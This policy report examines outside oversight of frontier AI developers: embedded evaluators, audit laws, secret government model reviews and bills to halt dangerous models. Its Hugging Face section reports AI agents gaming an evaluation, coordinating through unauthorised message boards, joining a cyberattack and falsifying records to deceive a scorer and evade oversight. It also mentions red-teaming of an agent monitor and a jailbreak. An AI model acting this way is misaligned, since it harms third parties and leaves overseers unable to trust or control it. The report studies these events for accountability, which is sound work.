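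METR is the only outside evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less than METR but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Because SecureBio is in the lowest tier, Anthropic can stop it from publishing its review.

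METR's position probably lies between AAL-2 and AAL-3 on Brundage and colleagues' scale. The team is there continuously, but it cannot see how the models are built. It is also small, and Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes him along with several people in his industry who are more enthusiastic.

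METR gave an early indication of its independence on 5 November, when it reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. This was awkward for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. The work began before the embedded team's and is separate from it, but it drew on internal data and interviews with researchers, so it shows what access can produce. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic had removed the explanation of what was driving the speedup because competitors could copy it, but outsiders would need that information to judge whether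 the speedup will continue.

OpenAI has not publicly matched this arrangement, although Altman promised in September that it would. In mid-October it had yet to present a plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It has, however, let outsiders in for particular tasks. METR lists a three-week exercise, published on 22 October, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new weaknesses. A similar METR exercise at Anthropic in March also found problems that the company's own staff had missed.

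### The Hugging Face investigation

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to the most thorough outside investigation of an AI incident so far. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. Faults in the test made some tasks impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, and discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

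OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible for the Hugging Face incident, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let in two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their terms and findings.

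The investigators could ask seven questions. Six concerned which models took part, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, and whether they had hidden what they did or worked together. OpenAI added a seventh, on whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. The agreement excluded the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the quality of the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a recurrence. It also excluded earlier incidents during training and a later incident in which agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

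OpenAI initially allowed the investigators two days on its premises. They had about 285 records of individual agents' work, which they said was too few. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided about 1,300 records, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. The investigators also talked to nine OpenAI researchers. They say the extra material greatly improved their report, which suggests that limiting them to two days would have made it much worse.

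The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and only secondarily, if at all, to steal answers. The agents believed that the scorer would read their records and disqualify any agent that cheated, so they looked for ways to falsify the records. About 7 per cent of the records contained falsified commands. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments, but they could not rule out that some agents had erased evidence without leaving a trace.

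Much else remained uncertain. The investigators could not run the internal model that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. The material was far too much for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, called this method unacceptable if models really are conspiring. METR writes in its report that nobody could have analysed so much data in the time available without AI. Both points are fair, so before the next incident investigators need a model that they have good reason to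 trust.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. For example, it limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators kept the right to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without acknowledgement, and they said it had not. The public therefore has independent evidence of what the agents did, but must rely mostly on OpenAI's own account to judge whether its precautions were adequate.

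The report also gives a good reason for embedding evaluators. Several OpenAI researchers said the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. An evaluator who talked to those researchers every week could have learned of this before the attack, and might have asked whether the test environment was ready for such models. But OpenAI's own researchers knew about the message boards and the attack still happened, so an evaluator would also have needed someone obliged to consider their concerns.

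### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Two months after the attack, on 29 September, President Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on how the companies should check themselves. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which requires four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
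2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The arrangement is sensible but limited. It covers companies that had not promised to admit embedded evaluators, but its third layer is vague. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has appointed no common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. One company could admit a team like METR's while another hired a consultant for a few weeks, and both could claim to have complied.

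The auditors' findings go to the board committee. The quoted text does not require anyone to publish them and sets no penalty for a company that ignores them. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Breaking a public promise might still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, but nobody has tested this. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. In November Amodei included audits and embedded evaluators in his outline for a federal law.

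### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois had already gone further in July, when it became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) otherwise resembles the laws of California and New York, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. From 1 January 2028, a developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can seek them.

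The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. A summary of the audit and a redacted report must be published within 30 days and sent to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. That makes the Illinois audit stronger than the accord's third layer on publication and enforcement. A legal duty also addresses a problem Brundage and colleagues raise, that only careful companies bear the cost of voluntary audits.

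The audit mainly checks whether a company followed its own safety framework. If the company committed to testing each model for hacking skills before using it internally, the auditor can compare the dates of the test and the first internal use, but a commitment to "appropriate" safeguards gives the auditor little to check. In the dispute between OpenAI and the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have examined OpenAI's unpublished evidence on whether the model could work independently, but would still have had to decide what the ambiguous framework meant.

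California legislators took a different approach in two bills from 2025, neither of which would have made audits compulsory. Under an early version of SB 813, the attorney general would license private organisations to set standards and certify developers that met them. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain a defence in lawsuits over injuries or damage to property. AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with the state, which would publish a list of them and give people a way to report misconduct.

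The reward in SB 813 might have persuaded companies to take part voluntarily, but it would also have given them a strong reason to choose the most lenient certifier. People harmed by a certified model would have borne part of the cost. Much would have depended on whether the attorney general was willing to withdraw a certifier's licence. The register in AB 1405 would have made it easier to trace a bad auditor, but could not by itself have shown whether an audit was any good.

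### Auditors who depend on the company

An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient with the client. A company that expects a harsh report can look for a different auditor, and if enough companies do this, the lenient firms get most of the work. The classic case is Arthur Andersen, which approved accounts that concealed enormous debts at the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and slightly more from selling it other services.

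Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board registers auditors of listed companies, sets their standards, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. The act also stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and it gave the choice of auditor to independent directors instead of managers, though the company still pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, along with disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and experiments with other ways to pay auditors.

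Illinois has copied only part of this system. Its ban on a financial interest presumably does not cover the audit fee, since the developer has to hire the auditor. Nobody inspects the auditors' work, either. Anthropic's evaluators are barred from owning its shares or taking funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. But one of its early partners is Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, and Tom's Hardware reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Faculty could be honest and still be in much the same position as Andersen, which had other business with the company it was checking.

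METR avoids the problem of fees. Donors support it, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. But it needs companies to give it access. In a footnote to the report, the investigators say they knew that they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Their candid admission shows that an unpaid auditor can also depend on a company's goodwill.

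Boeing's experience is a warning to governments that lack AI expertise and will be tempted to depend on AI companies' own employees for oversight. The Federal Aviation Administration lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the company's aircraft on its behalf, partly because the agency lacks the staff and expertise. Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Congressional investigators later found that some of the employees doing this work had known of safety concerns and failed to pass them on. Congress then gave the agency more control over who does the work and prohibited Boeing from interfering with those employees.

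Nuclear inspectors have the most independence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. They can go almost anywhere at any time, they publish their findings, and they are moved after several years so they do not grow too close to the staff. The commission can also fine the operator or shut down the reactor. Even so, while inspectors were on site at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, acid ate a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel over several years before workers discovered it in 2002.

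Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the officials whom regulators place in large banks. Both have similar day-to-day access, but bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have a legal right to be on site, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation and its only power is to publish what it finds. Some federal bills and drafts would give outside examiners a legal basis.

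## Classified government review of new models in 2026

Government examiners can have legal powers that METR lacks, but the public may learn even less from them. The United States began to set up its own review of new models in 2026, after Anthropic decided in April to release Mythos only to chosen partners. The company feared that attackers would use the model's coding skills against critical infrastructure, according to Traders Union's *White House delay on AI testing order raises regulatory risk*. The fear was reasonable, but the restricted release let one company decide which organisations could first use Mythos to look for their own weaknesses. Officials came under growing pressure to create a formal review.

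On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that CAISI would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* reported that the department later deleted the details from its website without explanation. President Trump also planned to sign an order on frontier AI that month. He called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly because technology executives had objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The draft order provided for a 90-day review before release. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes that review as mandatory, but Traders Union calls it voluntary, and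 The Washington Times (2026) says the draft presented it as voluntary.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three bodies 60 days to design a review. They were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the military and intercepts foreign communications, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They only had to consult the Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs. The review has three steps:

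1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
2. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

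The order says that none of this authorises mandatory licensing. It covers only models with "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help make biological weapons would not be covered unless it also had those capabilities.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, not at public release as news reports often suggest. The order does not limit how long those partners may have the model before everyone else does. The tests and the threshold for a covered model are part of a "classified benchmarking process", and officials share its results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order neither classifies the rules for taking part nor requires anyone to publish them.

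### The summer's interventions

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI had published evaluations of Chinese models, including one that found security flaws in DeepSeek's. Republican Senator Ted Budd supported a role for the NSA but asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. His *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) argues that public findings help other researchers and warn American businesses away from unsafe models.

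On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar all foreign nationals from accessing two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to ensure it complied. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

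According to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, Amazon had reportedly told the administration about a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. Officials worried that China could gain access, but Anthropic thought the problem was narrow. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored access the next day, so some sources count 19 days. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick's letter referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. He also said that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). Another developer could not learn from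 either phrase how to avoid similar controls.

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The limited release lasted about two weeks, and the general release followed on 9 July.

A White House official told Semafor that the agencies had finished the framework for future reviews by 1 August, as the order required. Three days later, officials discussed it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. They planned to give the details only to companies that took part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A company outside the meetings would therefore have to decide whether to join without seeing the rules. Nolan reports that critics feared Washington was quietly deciding who would get a head start. Forlini (2026) reports in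 *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### CAISI and the Super Intelligence Force

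The Commerce Department assigns CAISI, which was never a regulator, to develop and run evaluations with the military and intelligence agencies and to oppose foreign rules that it considers a needless burden on American technology. In the autumn the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because Trump had told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

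An Associated Press report from November, published in Spanish by N+ as *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, describes the centre as a weak institution. It has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lasted a few days, and the next resigned after a few months, according to the report. However, in a letter of 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna cited press accounts that the White House had ousted both (Khanna, 2026). Two former officials said a White House office had recently asked the centre to report to it informally. Critics fear the office could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

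The centre still publishes some work. In October it issued ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA for handling incidents in which AI agents get round their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Its partner Scale AI published a test of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or bad purposes, and ran it on about 30 models. But neither publication includes what the government found when it examined a new American model before release.

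Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the Force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* also lists as members senior officials from the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government should do. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, it will also review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and suggest improvements under existing legal powers.

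The Force had begun work by 16 October, so its report should be ready around the middle of February 2027. It told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December its members met the companies that had signed the White House accord and set dates for some of the companies' promises, including 31 December for hiring an outside auditor (*US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, CNA, 2026). The companies now have somebody in government to answer to, though the Force is accountable only to the White House.

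### Five questions about the review

Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release, as they have long done with other technologies with both civilian and military uses. She questions whether officials follow known rules or use their discretion. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) lists what a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to find out.

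De Mooy first addresses which models the review covers. Under the order, the review concerns hacking and the NSA director decides, but developers also need to know which capabilities count and how strong the evidence must be. She thinks a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will review the model, which is not possible at present. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money, but the ones it names work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

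The order is clearer on the time limit, though "up to 30 days" leaves open when the period starts, whether officials can extend it and what happens when it ends. If the government asks for two more weeks after 30 days, the company may refuse because the scheme is voluntary, but it will remember what happened to Anthropic in June. De Mooy would set a maximum period, after which the company could release the model unless the government named a legal power to stop it and gave its reasons. Each review would end with a written explanation and one of a few defined outcomes, such as approval, approval with conditions or a limited release.

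Her third question is who gets early access. Anthropic chose the partners for Mythos by itself in April, but the government now helps to choose. In August about 100 organisations had early access, and the government had not published the criteria for choosing them. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify. The choice matters because a bank or software company that gets a powerful model early can find and repair flaws in its own systems before others do, and may also gain a commercial advantage. De Mooy expects small firms, researchers and civil society groups to lose out because they have no standing to negotiate. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the government's standards institute publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

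The order provides no appeal. It includes the usual clause in executive orders saying that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. De Mooy wants developers to receive the decision and the evidence for it in writing, with only narrow redactions, and to have a way to get the restriction lifted and a right to appeal to a different authority. Anthropic would have struggled to use a right of appeal in June because it did not know exactly what the government objected to.

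Finally, De Mooy addresses public reporting, which the order does not require. She suggests yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, plus an unclassified summary for Congress and a prompt announcement whenever the government restricts a model. She would keep technical findings secret but disclose that a review took place and how it ended. The public knows about the summer's interventions mainly because the companies announced them and journalists asked questions. The intelligence committees of Congress can examine the NSA's classified work, so the agency does have a forum in Bovens's sense, but committee members can tell voters little of what they learn.

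### Dean Ball on unpublished licensing

When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, warned that the voluntary scheme would become compulsory licensing. By late June he thought events had proved him right. In *What Should Be Done*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he pointed out that the government had withdrawn Fable from the public and then had GPT-5.6 limited to a small group of American companies. A developer that skipped the voluntary review could expect similar restrictions. Licence applicants can normally look up the requirements, but Ball believed that nobody knew them in this case, including the officials in charge. He expected the government to keep refusing general releases until it had a safety standard, and doubted that it had the technical staff to write a good one soon.

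Ball also thinks such delays do more harm than officials realise. A company earns back much of the cost of a frontier model in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. Investors are paying for data centres because they expect the whole world to buy AI services, and they would not build those centres to serve 100 approved companies. Developers need many real users to find out which safeguards work. And if only a few already powerful organisations, including the federal government, can use the best models, he fears they will use them in ways the public cannot see.

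Ball has an interest in the matter because the government had restricted a model made by his employer, OpenAI, although he says he was not speaking for the company. He calls the government's security concerns serious and blames people who had spent the previous year playing them down. His forecast of repeated refusals soon proved wrong, because both Fable and GPT-5.6 were generally available by 9 July. But the government approved them without publishing a standard, so his main objection stands. De Mooy also thinks companies cooperate because they expect resisting to hurt them more. "Licensing" is therefore a fair description of the effect, even though the order gives the government no power to license anything.

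### Public thresholds and secret tests

The White House has not explained why it kept the framework secret, and it declined to comment to Axios. There is still a good case for keeping the tests secret. If developers know the questions, they can train a model to do well, or to fail so that it escapes review, without changing how dangerous it is. Scale AI withheld the questions in its chemistry test partly because models learn widely available ones, an executive told FedScoop in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. An enemy could also learn from a detailed list of hacking tests which attacks worry the government and which it has overlooked. Several federal officials have warned that foreign spies might target any unreleased models the government holds.

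All of this justifies keeping test questions, detailed results and the models themselves secret. The case for hiding deadlines, appeal procedures and the number of models reviewed last year is weaker, because it is less clear how an enemy could exploit them.

De Mooy proposes following the traditional model of export controls. The government published the encryption key length or processor performance above which controls applied. Companies could check their products against these thresholds, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. For AI, the government would publish the kinds of automated hacking that trigger a review, perhaps with a compute threshold as a first screen, and keep its tests secret.

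The comparison works well for the procedure but less well for the threshold. An engineer knows the length of an encryption key from the design, but a developer learns what a model can do only by testing it, and NSA testers may discover capabilities that the company did not. If the published criterion were the ability to find and exploit an unknown flaw in a major operating system without human help, a model could fall short in the company's test but meet the criterion in the NSA's. A compute threshold would avoid that problem, but it has the same gaps here as in the disclosure laws, so De Mooy would use it only to decide which models to examine more closely. She would also have officials consider later changes to a model and how widely the company planned to release it.

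Export controls do not guarantee public rules, either. The June directive against Anthropic was an export control, but the Commerce Department imposed it by letter on one company, without a published threshold. Officials may sometimes need to act fast, but De Mooy's model would restrain them only if they had to state their reasons and legal basis afterward, at least to a body that could overrule them.

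## Who could legally stop a dangerous model

A statute could specify in advance when the government may stop a model, which official decides and who can overrule that official. Congress has not passed one, but members of both parties, Anthropic and OpenAI have drafted proposals. The proposals differ most in what happens when the evidence is unclear. That will happen often, because nobody can yet measure reliably how dangerous a model is. In such cases the developer could still use the model if the law required the government to prove it dangerous, but not if the law required the developer to prove it safe.

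### The FRONTIER Act

The leading House bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety plan and hire licensed auditors every six months, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. It would also give CAISI $300 million over three years. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. They introduced a separate safety bill, the FRONTIER Act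 (H.R. 9925), on 23 July, with two more sponsors from each party.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, internal use or release, but only if the Secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The model must have helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evaded control. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending" and applies the word to the risk, so the harm could still be months away. That makes the test easier to meet than it sounds, though a court might read it more narrowly.

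The Secretary can act on information from anyone. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also undergo assessments by licensed private evaluators. If the evaluators conclude that a model's safeguards are inadequate and that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk, they must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. An order then goes through up to four stages:

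1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must share the evidence and show that it is adequate.
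3. The Secretary can issue a final order with a written statement of facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time on a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal. The court can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, and the order stays in force meanwhile unless the judge suspends it.

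Under the bill, each order must describe the conduct that creates the risk and what would end the restriction. The Secretary must send it to congressional committees within three days and publish final orders with limited redactions. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic had none of these protections in June, but the bill might not have prevented that month's directive, because the Commerce Department could have said that its concern was foreign access.

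The weak point is the first 45 days. The Secretary can choose the officer who runs the hearing, and until there is a final order, courts can review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse, it seems no court would ever rule on whether it had been justified. The Secretary could not repeat the order without materially different facts, but even one halt would be expensive if, as Dean Ball argues, a developer earns back much of a model's cost in its first few months.

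Ignoring an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and individuals who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would normally also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a company could not escape it through distillation.

Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill keeps a power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the bill.

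### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before it could stop a dangerous model.

*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the bill's procedure. The government could halt the release or use of a model only to prevent a foreseeable, near-term disaster that would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a loss of control over the model. (The FRONTIER Act's list also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.) Outside evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then petition a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other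 federal agency could suspend the model.

*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Courts usually uphold an agency's technical judgements if they are reasonable, even if the judge would have decided differently. Here the judge would start afresh, and the department would need its own detailed case, separate from the evaluators' findings. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

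Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models on catastrophic-risk grounds, so he thinks it would probably make a court order harder to get than it is now. Evaluators would certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim shares these criticisms but still prefers the draft to the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

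Anthropic has said little in the draft's defence. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. The best argument for the draft is probably what happened in June, when a letter without specifics made Anthropic switch off two models. A judge would have demanded the specifics, and the president cannot dismiss a judge. This supports quick review by a court, which Congress could add to the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders, but it does not explain why a judge should ignore the views of people who have tested the model. The draft is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's position in June, when he wanted the government to be able to block models that failed mandatory tests, because a failed test would not be enough to block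 a model under the draft.

### Approval before release

Drug regulation puts the burden of proof on the company. A manufacturer cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agrees that trials show it is safe and effective. Before the first trial on people, the company must also submit its plans and wait 30 days, during which the FDA can put the trial on hold. A similar agency for AI would have to approve a model before its release, and could also require permission for internal use, the nearest equivalent to a trial.

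Hashim and colleagues describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing system, in which developers need approval before they can release an advanced model. Private organisations would do the testing. Under the SAFE AI Act, a draft by two House Democrats and Republican Celeste Maloy, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before both internal use and release. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require human oversight of research, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI development.

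The comparison with drugs is weaker on evidence of safety. A drug trial can count the patients who recover and those who are harmed, but no trial can count the disasters that a model would cause if it escaped. Developers also keep changing their models after release, whereas an approved pill stays the same. An agency that insisted on proof of safety might approve nothing, or get used to accepting weak proof.

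OpenAI would require tests but let the developer decide whether to release the model. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that democratic governments should ultimately determine the rules and that no single company should decide how fast AI advances. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend safeguards. The developer would then publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI's proposal to add responsibilities only as CAISI becomes able to handle them is sensible for a body with a budget of $10 million a year, but a company that ignored CAISI's advice would suffer mainly embarrassment.

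Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar instead want a permanent ban on developing or deploying "artificial superintelligence", and announced plans for a bill on 3 September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes their definition, which covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" or could dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the government. An emergency order would come too late against such a system, so there is a case for banning it in advance. But it is hard to know when a company is about to build one. Models already outperform most people on many tests, and a developer learns what a new model can do only after training it, so the ban would need an earlier warning sign, such as a compute threshold.

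| Design | What it could stop | Who starts the process | Evidence needed | Who decides, and for how long | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Development, internal use, release | The Commerce Secretary, sometimes after a report from evaluators | A present or impending catastrophic risk | The Secretary; up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Hearing in the department, then a federal court |
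| Anthropic's draft | Release or use | The Commerce Department, by petition | A near-term risk from one of three sources | A federal judge; no limit reported | Presumably a higher federal court |
| Agency like the FDA | Release, and perhaps internal use | The developer, by applying | The developer's proof of safety | The agency; until it approves | Usually within the agency, then the courts |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nothing | The developer, before public release | CAISI's evaluation | The developer | None needed |
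| Sanders and Casar's ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Congress, by passing the law | The system meets the definition | Congress; permanently | Presumably a lawsuit over whether the definition applies |

Every design assumes the company can obey an order to stop. In July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways of shutting them down. Such mechanisms would not help with a model whose weights are already public, because anyone could have a copy.

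### A 10 per cent risk from an internal model

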